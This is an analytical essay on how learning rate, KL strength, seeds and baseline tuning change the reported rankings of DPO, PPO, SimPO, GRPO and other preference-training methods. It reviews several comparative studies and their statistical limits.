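Nobody knows whether a lower learning rate would have stabilized the two 1B runs that collapsed in Huang and colleagues' summarization study. To answer such questions, researchers have to train the same model across a grid of settings. DPO suits this well because it has two main settings, the learning rate and the KL strength $\beta$.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained such a grid at five model sizes. Their study comes closest to a multiverse analysis of preference training in which every model was actually trained.

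### What the two settings do

For a single preference pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big], \qquad \lambda = \sigma\big(-\beta\,[h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)]\big),$$

where $h_\theta$ is again the shift in an answer's log-probability since SFT. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, interpret $\lambda$ as the weight of the pair. It starts at 0.5 and falls as the model comes to favor the chosen answer, so pairs that the model has already learned count for less.

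The weight drops to 0.1 when $\beta$ times the gap $h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)$ reaches 2.2, which means a gap of 55 at $\beta = 0.04$ and 220 at $\beta = 0.01$. The lower $\beta$ therefore lets the same pair push the model about four times as far before its influence fades. The extra factor of $\beta$ at the front matters less, because Adam rescales gradients. The learning rate determines how quickly the model covers that distance. The two settings can partly offset each other, so it makes sense to tune them together.

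### Eighteen ways to train one model

Mahadik and colleagues used open Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters. After SFT, they ran DPO for one pass over 258,622 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct, an open dataset released with Olmo 3. They tested the same nine settings at every size, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. At each size, they then added settings that seemed likely to give good results, bringing the total at 4B to 18. Training and evaluation took about 11,849 hours on H100 chips, including runs with some Llama models and a second dataset.

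They tested the models on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, for which two language models separately judged the quality of the same answers. The other seven are static benchmarks with fixed scoring rules, covering science questions, math problems, common sense, truthfulness and following precise instructions. Most of these measure whether DPO preserves a model's abilities, which is only indirectly relevant to alignment.

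One of the chat benchmarks gives an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess. The judge compares a model's answers with those of other chatbots, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into ratings. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the estimated probability that the judge prefers A's answer is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

At 4B, the best and worst settings differ by about 295 Elo points, so the best setting beats the worst with probability $1/(1 + 10^{-295/400})$, or about 84.5%. Reward models use the same formula in different units, and 295 Elo points correspond to a reward gap of 1.70.

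| Comparison at 4B | Elo gap | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best DPO setting against worst | 295 | 84.5% |
| DPO against SFT | 176 | 73.3% |
| SFT against worst DPO setting | 119 | 66.5% |

The last row is calculated by subtraction and assumes that the 176 points are the best setting's gain, which is the natural reading. On that reading, the choice of learning rate and KL strength moved the score about 1.7 times as much as DPO did at its best, and the worst settings left the model scoring lower than before training.

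The 295 points come from a plot of 16 of the 18 settings. The plot leaves out the two lowest learning rates, one of which had the best average over the four chat benchmarks, so the full range may be somewhat larger.

### What a reader can infer from one cell

Most papers report only one cell of a grid like this. One cell is good evidence that DPO can reach a certain score with a certain model and setting, but weak evidence about how DPO compares with another method. Suppose a paper presented the best 4B run as a new algorithm and the worst as its DPO baseline. It would report a win rate of 84.5%, even though both runs used DPO. Few researchers would choose such a weak baseline, but a gap of 100 points, about a third of the range, would still give a win rate of 64%, enough to look like a real improvement.

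To interpret a single cell, readers need to know how the researchers chose it and how thoroughly they tuned the baseline. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) describes a common practice of comparing new methods by their best variant after a grid search. If both searches were equally thorough, this is a fair comparison of the best each method can do, but someone who can do only one or two runs can't learn from it what to expect.

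The grid used only one training seed per setting, so some of the 295-point gap between the best and worst scores must be noise. Picking the extremes of many noisy scores also exaggerates the gap. If the settings made no difference and scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best and worst of 16 runs would still differ by about 70 points on average. For noise alone to produce a 295-point gap, the standard deviation would have to be about 84 points. Nobody has measured the actual standard deviation between seeds for this grid. The Elo test adds some noise too, because it samples both the answers and the judgments at random.

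The study contains evidence that the settings do matter. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the nine shared settings at each model size by average chat score and compared the rankings with Spearman correlations, which are 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlations between the 4B, 8B and 14B models range from 0.48 to 0.82, even though each model had its own training runs. If the differences between settings were only noise, the correlations would scatter around zero. The broad pattern is therefore probably real, but which setting is best and the exact size of the gap are less certain.

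Running more seeds would have been feasible in at least part of the study. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine-setting grid on a smaller dataset at all five sizes, which took 507 GPU-hours of training. Two more seeds per setting would have added about 1,000 GPU-hours of training, plus evaluation.

### The best setting depends on the test

To combine benchmarks with different scales, Mahadik and colleagues rescale each one to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and then average them. The best setting for the chat average was never the best for the static average:

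| Model | Settings tried | Best for chat: learning rate, β | Best for static: learning rate, β | Correlation between judges on chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 18 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 15 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 17 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 0.95 |

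At 4B parameters and above, the learning rate that scores best on the static benchmarks is five to ten times higher than the one that scores best on the chat benchmarks. A team that tunes DPO on static benchmarks and then reports chat quality will understate how well DPO can do on chat. Several of the best settings are at the edge of the grid, including every one with $\beta = 0.01$, so the true optimum may be outside it.

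Chat benchmarks tend to rank settings similarly. Their average pairwise correlation is between 0.47 and 0.84, depending on model size, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for static benchmarks. Some of this difference is expected because the chat benchmarks share a judge and the static ones deliberately cover different skills. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, AlpacaEval's ranking correlated negatively with those of all three other chat benchmarks, so a team that used only AlpacaEval could easily have picked a setting that scored poorly on the others.

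The two judges gave similar overall rankings from 1.7B up but not at 0.6B, possibly because the smallest model's answers were too alike to tell apart reliably. They agreed closely on the 4B Elo ratings (0.93), so the pattern behind the 295 points doesn't depend on one judge. But both judged the same answers and may share biases, such as favoring longer ones. Mahadik and colleagues list a length correction for only one of the four chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval.

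Instead of running benchmarks, a team could choose the setting with the lowest validation loss, which is the DPO loss on preference pairs held back from training. To measure the cost of such a rule, Mahadik and colleagues use normalized regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of the chosen setting}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}.$$

Regret is 0 for the best setting and 1 for the worst. Averaged over the five model sizes, choosing by validation loss gave a regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on chat and 0.53 on all eleven benchmarks. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest validation loss was the worst one for chat.

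The loss is unreliable partly because its formula contains $\beta$. If training has opened a gap of 20 between the chosen and rejected answers in a pair, the loss is 0.60 with $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.37 with $\beta = 0.04$, although the models separate the answers equally well. Comparing learning rates only within a fixed $\beta$ removes this problem, but the loss was still unreliable. Its correlation with the average score across all benchmarks ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B.

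The loss was of some use for choosing settings for static benchmarks in an earlier search with differently trained SFT models. The setting with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.16 on those benchmarks and was the best choice for them at both 4B and 14B. Its average regret on chat was 0.39, so choosing by loss would still have been a poor way to tune a baseline for a chat comparison.

Other internal scores can also be misleading. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) sweeps $\beta$ on three 7B models and tracks the preference margin, which measures how strongly a model favors chosen answers over rejected ones. On LLaMA-2-7B, logic ability fell as the margin rose (r = −0.91). Training at a high $\beta$ also caused losses of ability that remained after the researchers lowered $\beta$, so the final $\beta$ doesn't fully describe such a run.

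### Borrowed settings

Researchers often take a baseline's settings from an earlier paper or a smaller model, which saves a lot of computing. In this study, settings borrowed this way would often have worked poorly. The rankings of the nine shared settings by chat score were similar at 0.6B and 1.7B, and similar among the three larger models, but every correlation between a smaller model's ranking and a larger model's was negative.

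Parameter counts are a poor guide to whether the best setting for one model will work on another. Across all eleven benchmarks, the best of the nine settings at 0.6B had a regret of only 0.29 at 8B, but the best at 1.7B had a regret of 0.997 at 4B. A researcher could have tuned DPO at 1.7B, reused that setting for a 4B baseline and then tuned a new method at 4B. Each step would have been easy to defend in a methods section, but the baseline would have had almost the worst of the nine settings.

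Settings also did not carry over reliably between datasets. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine-setting grid with UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from an AI model, and kept the same SFT models and benchmarks. The best Dolci setting had a regret on UltraFeedback of 0 at 0.6B, 0.25 at 1.7B, 0.67 at 4B, and 1.00 at 8B and 14B, where it was the worst of the nine.

The difference in training length may partly explain why the best learning rate differed between the datasets. UltraFeedback is smaller, so one pass took about 469 steps, compared with 2,031 on Dolci. At 8B and 14B, the best learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶ on Dolci and 4 × 10⁻⁶ on UltraFeedback. Multiplying rate by steps gives 0.0020 and 0.0019, so the higher rate may largely have made up for the shorter training. The experiment can't confirm this, because 4 × 10⁻⁶ was the highest rate tried and the best $\beta$ changed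 as well. If it did, a reported learning rate is hard to interpret without the number of steps.

A short search on the target model works better than borrowing settings. After 600 steps, about 30% of a full Dolci run, the candidates' rankings on all eleven benchmarks correlated with their final rankings at 0.63 to 0.90. At 4B, the candidate ranked first at that point also finished first. A team can therefore tune a baseline reasonably well without training every candidate to the end.

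### Are the bad settings a fair test?

The full range of 295 points arguably overstates the doubt about a published result, because the grid includes settings that no competent team would present as a success, such as those where the model scores below its own SFT checkpoint.

This objection is partly right, but the published figures limit how much it can reduce the range. If we discard every 4B setting that scored below SFT, the rest lie between 0 and 176 points above it, again taking 176 as the best gain. This cuts the range by at least 40%, from 295 points to at most 176, but the range could still be as large as the whole benefit of DPO. The filter also depends on the results, since it removes every case in which DPO did harm, so it is sensible for choosing a model to release but circular as evidence that DPO helps.

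A better filter would use only what engineers knew beforehand, such as the ranges that others search. Pan and colleagues, following earlier work, tried learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ and $\beta$ from 0.005 to 1.0. Only 6 of the 18 settings at 4B fall within those ranges, as do 4 of the 16 in the plot that the 295 points come from. By that standard, most of the settings in the plot use unusually high learning rates.

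But the same limits would exclude some of the best settings. At 4B, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best overall result across all eleven benchmarks. On UltraFeedback, which Pan and colleagues used for two of their four models, 4 × 10⁻⁶ was best at every size. For one of those two models, they ended up with the highest learning rate and the lowest $\beta$ in their search range. The studies differ in their SFT data and benchmarks, so neither refutes the other, but common practice is evidently a weak guide to which settings are reasonable.

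We could instead keep only settings that were best at some Qwen3 size on the same data, since each would be reasonable to try at 4B. At 4B, the best setting from 8B had a regret of 0.03, and the best from 1.7B had a regret of 0.997. These two settings alone span nearly the whole range of regret across the nine shared settings, so removing careless choices doesn't necessarily reduce the spread much.

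Regret doesn't measure how many Elo points that range spans. The paper's text gives only the overall Elo range, so finding the spread for a particular subset requires the score tables that Mahadik and colleagues released. A critic who considers some settings unreasonable can drop them and recalculate the spread without training anything.

### A lead that shrinks as the baseline improves

The objection also assumes that researchers tune their baselines as carefully as their own method. An older example shows how much this can matter. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, meant to keep what predicts human preference and discard distractions such as length. They trained a 7B chat model with PPO against this reward model and against several ordinary ones, then asked GPT-4 to compare the answers.

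The InfoRM paper is unusual in reporting the comparison for several settings of the baselines. The table gives InfoRM's lead (the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost) on three sets of prompts. The first two come from Anthropic's human preference data, and the third, AlpacaFarm, is a set of general instructions. WARM is a rival method that averages the weights of several reward models.

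| Baseline | Learning rate | KL strength | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with KL penalty | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 25.6 |
| Standard, with KL penalty | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 50.8 | 49.0 | 22.4 |
| Standard, with KL penalty | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 38.3 | 40.2 | 21.0 |
| Standard, with KL penalty | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 29.5 | 32.9 | 12.2 |
| Standard, with KL penalty | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 18.8 |
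| Standard, with KL penalty | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 42.2 | 53.9 | 29.9 |
| WARM | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | not listed | 32.5 | 52.4 | 19.4 |
| WARM | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | not listed | 15.6 | 37.1 | 1.1 |
| WARM | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | not listed | 31.3 | 49.7 | 27.2 |

InfoRM leads in every row, and Miao and colleagues rightly compare it with the best-tuned baselines in their main table. But the size of the lead depends heavily on the baseline's settings. On helpfulness, the lead over the standard reward model falls from 52 points to under 30 as the baseline improves. On AlpacaFarm, the lead over WARM falls from 27 points to 1.

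The middle learning rate does better than both of its neighbors for both baselines on all three sets of prompts, so the pattern is unlikely to be luck. But the tested learning rates are two to five times apart and the KL strengths mostly ten times apart, so a finer search might have found stronger baselines and reduced InfoRM's lead further. If the paper had compared InfoRM only with WARM at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, readers could not have known that halving that rate would erase nearly all of the lead on AlpacaFarm.

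## Whether twenty variants of DPO differ

The same doubt about baselines applies to DPO, now the usual baseline for a family of methods. Since 2023, researchers have proposed more than twenty variants of its loss, typically with a table in which the new loss scores best. Three later studies trained the same models on the same data with many methods, which helps separate the effect of the loss from the effect of tuning.

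### PPO against DPO

An earlier dispute was about DPO itself. In early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, but the best-known products, such as ChatGPT, used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the mismatch in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*

Their theoretical objection to DPO uses a toy model with three possible answers. The starting model gives each of the first two answers half the time and never gives the third. The only preference pair ranks the first answer above the second. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of those two answers, so it reaches its minimum once the second has probability zero, even if the third now has probability 0.9. PPO can't produce this result, because the KL penalty for an answer that the starting model never gives is infinite. The example proves that DPO can drift toward answers outside its data, but not that it does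 so in practice.

In dialogue experiments, even plain PPO beat DPO (0.706 against 0.611, as scored by an outside reward model). In programming, which method did better depended on the PPO implementation. On introductory problems from APPS, a 34B model solved 38.6% after SFT, 34.2% after an iterative form of DPO and 18.0% after plain PPO. When Xu and colleagues normalized the advantages, enlarged the batch and let the reference model in the KL penalty slowly follow the policy, the model solved 44.4% after PPO. If they had tested only plain PPO, they would have reported that DPO beat it on these problems.

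Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less. For the main results, they fixed its learning rate at 10⁻⁶ and β at 0.1 and varied only the batch size. In a separate check, varying β between 0.05 and 0.2 made almost no difference on dialogue, but the best chat settings in Mahadik and colleagues' grid all used a lower β, either 0.01 or 0.02. The direct comparison on dialogue covered only 100 prompts. GPT-4 preferred PPO on 42 and DPO on 30, with 28 ties, a margin of about 1.4 standard errors.

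Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained a 13B model with both algorithms on five preference datasets and tested it on eleven benchmarks. PPO scored higher on every dataset, but by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, or 0.7 on average. It beat DPO by 2.9 points in coding and trailed it by 2.5 in truthfulness, so a different mix of benchmarks could have reversed the result. Changing the data made a far larger difference, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

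### New losses

Other researchers kept DPO's basic idea and changed the formula. A prominent example is SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define by the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\Big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. SimPO drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum, and asks the chosen answer to win by a margin γ. Meng and colleagues report leads over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. A year later, *MDPO* (2025), which proposes a DPO variant for math, repeats as background that SimPO significantly outperforms DPO.

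The SimPO results also give reason for caution about such claims. Meng and colleagues tested seven alternatives to DPO besides SimPO, and on AlpacaEval 2, with a Mistral 7B model they had fine-tuned themselves, six of the seven scored below DPO. These included IPO, KTO and ORPO, which their inventors had presented as advances. Any advantage they had in their original settings did not carry over to this one.

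### Equal searches for 17 algorithms

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tuned each algorithm with the same search. For each task, they tried all 27 combinations of three learning rates, three KL strengths and three values of one setting specific to the method. They ran more than 3,500 training runs on 2B models. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

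The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which some of the methods beat the SFT model, according to the larger of two judges. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, KTO learns from individual answers marked good or bad, and REINFORCE is a simple, earlier algorithm that PPO builds on.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
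| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

Here DPO beats PPO by about ten points, whereas PPO did better in the 2024 findings. But Spangher and colleagues used an online form of DPO that collects new preferences during training, which removes one of the main differences between the two methods.

Each win rate is measured on 200 prompts, which by my calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a method that beats SFT 60% of the time. Differences between two methods are harder to detect, and gaps below about 9 or 10 points could be noise from the prompts alone. The 18-point gap between DPO and IPO on the second task is larger than that, but the paper mentions no repeated training seeds, so one unlucky IPO run could explain part of it.

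The judge's accuracy is another reason for doubt. Spangher and colleagues put it at 70%. If the judge made random mistakes 30% of the time, no method could score above 70%, yet GRPO scored 75% on summaries. The judge must therefore either be more reliable on some pairs than on others or favor some feature of GRPO's summaries that has little to do with quality.

Searching the same grid for every method doesn't guarantee that the grid was wide enough. Most methods did best at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the lowest in the grid, so many of them might have done better at an even lower rate.

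### Eight losses at their best

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared fewer methods but tuned each more thoroughly. They tested eight losses, usually with at least six values of β and up to four learning rates each, and used about 651 GPU-days. They conclude that, after tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse.

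On summaries with a 3B model, the eight methods won between 87.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and DPO won 91.2%. With 500 test posts, each figure has a standard error of a little over one point, so only the lowest is clearly different from the rest. On Arena-Hard with an 8B model, SimPO scored 21.5, ORPO 20.9, IPO 19.1 and DPO 19.0, each give or take about two points. SimPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO could be real, but it is a third of the largest lead that the SimPO paper reports.

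The other four losses scored between 13.5 and 17.3. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO depend only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The other four separately raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score, even for pairs the model already ranks correctly. The researchers suggest that this leaves the model less capacity for harder pairs.

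They tested the grouping against all 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four. With 8B models, the observed split was the most extreme on every measure, which gives p = 1/70 (0.014), the smallest value this test can produce. That p-value is valid only if they chose the grouping before seeing the results. The same split reappeared with Mistral 7B on chat and with a 14B model on math, which is better evidence, although the math result is about the losses, not alignment. With 3B models, the groups were hard to tell apart.

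The study also shows that a comparison without tuning can make a method look much weaker than it is. The original version of ASFT, one of the four weaker losses, has no β, which amounts to setting β = 1. On summaries, tuning β raised its win rate by 43.4 points, from about 44% to 87%.

### Twenty losses with five seeds

Neither study reports how much the chat results would vary if someone repeated the training with the same method. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tried to measure this with about 240 runs on open Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B. In the central experiment, Li trained a 1.5B model with DPO and with each of 19 variants, using five seeds per method.

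All the training data comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the preference pairs are the model's own solutions to 7,473 of them. The main score is the percentage of 1,319 test problems answered correctly. The experiment is therefore relevant to DPO's loss as a training method, but it doesn't measure whether people would prefer the answers. The table lists the four highest averages, DPO and the two lowest:

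| Variant | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, a threshold of 0.05 is too high. If no variant differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Li applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and gives 0.05/19 = 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even though the tests aren't independent because they share five DPO runs. By that standard, no variant beat DPO, and only SimPO did worse.

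The order changed at 7B, where SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO with 83.9%, and SFT came last with 76.4%. Li concludes that model size can reverse the ranking of methods, while changing the loss shifts the score by only about one point. The second estimate is hard to reconcile with the table, where the scores for the best and worst losses differ by 15.7 points.

### The seeds that changed nothing

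After completing many of the runs, Li discovered that changing the seed had not affected most of them. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which decides the order in which a model sees its training examples, has its own seed. That seed defaults to 0, and the training program never set it. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples in the same order. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with seeds 42, 123 and 456.

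Li passed the seed to the sampler and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. The ranking held, but DPO's average fell to 49.08% and SimPO's fell from 43.44% to 38.67%. All five original scores were above the new averages, possibly because the one order they shared happened to be a good one. Three apparent replications had been a single draw. Not all the published results come from after the repair:

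| Results | Relation to the repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, 1.5B and 3B | After, for SFT and preference methods | Labeled as reruns, though most at 3B have one seed |
| Main comparison, 0.5B and 7B | Before | Nearly all reported spreads are exactly zero |
| Two ways of reading the answers | Before | The 1.5B scores match the original runs |
| Twenty variants at 1.5B | Unclear | See below |

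The description of the central experiment is inconsistent. According to the appendix, 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses for all five seeds, which is what the bug would cause. But accuracy varies across seeds for all 20. The evaluation always takes the most likely token, so identical models should give identical answers. DPO's average accuracy of 49.76% is close to the result after the bug was fixed, so the accuracies may come from runs after the fix and the remark about losses from runs before it. Otherwise, some of the t-tests treat copies of one run as independent evidence.

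### What five seeds can rule out

Even if the five seeds were genuine, the design would have much less power than Li states. Li puts the power, or the chance of detecting a true difference, at 80% for a difference of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations. Reaching that power would take about 26 runs per group, even without a correction for multiple tests. With five runs and a significance threshold of 0.0026, the power is about 2%. At DPO's spread of 2.27 points, the true difference would have to be nearly 8 points for the power to reach 80%.

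The finding that no variant won is therefore weak evidence against modest gains. The test would give a non-significant result about 93% of the time if a variant were truly 3 points better than DPO, and 99.7% of the time if it were no better. Such a result therefore favors no gain over a 3-point gain by a factor of 0.997/0.93, or about 1.07. A reader who began at even odds between the two should move to 52% for no gain.

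The scores are more informative than the significance results. With the same Bonferroni correction, the plausible range for ORPO's difference from DPO is about −2 to +10 points. A common alternative correction, which aims to limit false discoveries to 10% of all reported discoveries, would count both ORPO and DPOP as better than DPO. I'm not confident that ORPO's true gain is 4 points, though, because its average is the highest of 19 noisy averages. A new experiment on only ORPO and DPOP would be a fairer test.

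Detecting a 2-point gain with the full correction would take about 40 seeds per variant, or 800 runs. Those runs would need roughly 240 GPU-hours of training, about as much compute as the whole study used. Running many more seeds of DPO alone would take less compute and still improve all 19 comparisons, since noise in DPO's average affects each of them.

The evidence for the reversal at 7B is weaker. The result predates the repair, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO is based on effectively one run each. The reversal also depends on the rule for extracting answers. The strict rule requires the final number in a set format, while the flexible rule accepts the last number in the text. Under the flexible rule, DPO leads with 85.0%, and SimPO drops to fourth of five with 81.0%.

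At 7B, Li used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Li attributes the reversal to model size because LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3B. But two of the three LoRA scores at 3B, 18.04% and 6.90%, are identical to the original full-training scores to two decimal places. That would be a surprising coincidence, and it is possible that files were mixed up.

### SimPO with the wrong β

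SimPO's poor result at 1.5B is the only significant one in the experiment, and it has a likely explanation in the settings. Li writes that each variant used its published defaults. The table of settings lists SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. (The settings for most of the other variants do not appear at all.)

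In SimPO, a pair meets its target when the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by γ/β. With γ = 0.5 and β = 2.5, the target is 0.2, so the chosen answer's tokens must be about 1.2 times as likely, on average, as the rejected one's. With the same γ and β = 0.1, the target is 5 and the ratio is about 150. A model can hardly reach that ratio without making the rejected answers extremely improbable. Right and wrong solutions to the same problem share many words, so the right ones may become less likely too.

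Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO on math with Qwen models and found that a β of 20 worked best, the highest value they tried and 200 times Li's. Their tuned SimPO trailed DPO on GSM8K by 4.0 points at 7B and 1.5 points at 14B, compared with 11.5 points in Li's experiments. The models and data differ, so this doesn't prove that the low β caused Li's deficit, but a few runs at 1.5B with a higher β would settle whether it did. The low β didn't ruin SimPO in Li's 7B runs, perhaps because training changed the model too little to do much harm. SFT gained only 0.6 points there over the untrained model.

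### What "equal conditions" can mean

Li describes the comparison as controlled because the methods share their data, optimizer and learning rate. Sharing β as well looks like a further precaution, but β has different units in different losses. In DPO it multiplies a sum over all the tokens of an answer, and in SimPO it multiplies an average. For an answer of 200 tokens, a DPO β of 0.1 therefore corresponds roughly to a SimPO β of 20. The best values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found fit this pattern:

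| Model and task | Best β for DPO | Best β for SimPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, short summaries | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Llama 3B, chat | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Llama 8B, chat | 0.003 | 1 | 333 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.005 | 2 | 400 |
| Qwen 7B, math | 0.1 | 20 | 200 |
| Qwen 14B, math | 0.05 | 20 | 400 |

The ratio is smallest for summaries, which are short, and much larger for chat and math. Using the same settings for every method makes sense when they mean the same thing in each, as with the data and the starting model. A shared β favors whichever loss suits the chosen value. Even a shared learning rate can favor one loss over another, because losses differ in how much they change the model.

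An equal tuning budget, as in Spangher and colleagues' study, avoids that problem if the tuning ranges suit every method. A method's inventors usually know better than its critics which settings work well, so Spangher and colleagues consulted them. The same number of runs also tests the possible settings less thoroughly when a method has more of them to tune. SimPO needs a value for γ as well as β, so 27 runs test its combinations less thoroughly than DPO's.

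Gorbatovski and colleagues instead compared each method at the best setting they found. This favors methods tried at more settings, because the best of many noisy results tends to be higher than the best of a few. At 8B they tried 7 settings for SimPO, 18 for DPO and 36 for NCA, one of the weaker losses. If all settings were equally good and differed only by noise, the best of 36 would beat the best of 7 by about 0.8 standard deviations. The bias worked against their conclusion, since NCA still lost and SimPO did well. They also averaged each method's three best settings at 8B and found the same division between the two groups.

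Which kind of equal comparison is fair depends on how much tuning the reader can do. Someone who can do only one run needs to know how each method performs at the settings its inventors recommend, which none of the three studies measured systematically. Someone with 27 runs can use an equal-budget comparison, and a laboratory that will tune for weeks needs to know the best score each method can reach. A paper could serve all of them by reporting how each method's best score rises with the number of settings tried. At a minimum, it should list the settings it tried for every method, because "identical conditions" could describe any of these designs.

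## Normalization and clipping in GRPO

In Spangher and colleagues' comparison, GRPO did better on summaries than DPO or PPO. The algorithm's name isn't enough to repeat that result, because GRPO implementations differ in how they scale rewards, average over tokens and clip updates.

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 to train a model on math, and most of the experiments below also use math problems with answers that a program can check. These experiments provide evidence about an optimizer also used in RLHF, but they don't directly show whether training makes a model more helpful or less harmful.

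### Two divisions

For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, often 8 or 16, and each answer $y_i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The advantage compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. In its original form, which Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, write out in full, training maximizes the average over prompts of

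$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and the clip function work as in PPO, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model before training. The formula divides by $s$ inside the advantage and by the answer's length $|y_i|$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu and colleagues, 2025) argued that both divisions bias training and proposed a version without them, called Dr. GRPO.

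Take the standard deviation first. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With $n^+$ right answers and $n^-$ wrong ones, Wang and colleagues show that the advantages reduce to $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$ and $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$. For a group of eight, this gives:

| Right answers out of eight | Divided by $s$: right | Divided by $s$: wrong | Not divided: right | Not divided: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
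| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

The division triples the advantages when one answer is right but only doubles them when four are. It therefore increases the weight of questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong by about 50%, relative to questions it gets right half the time. This is the difficulty bias described in the Dr. GRPO critique.

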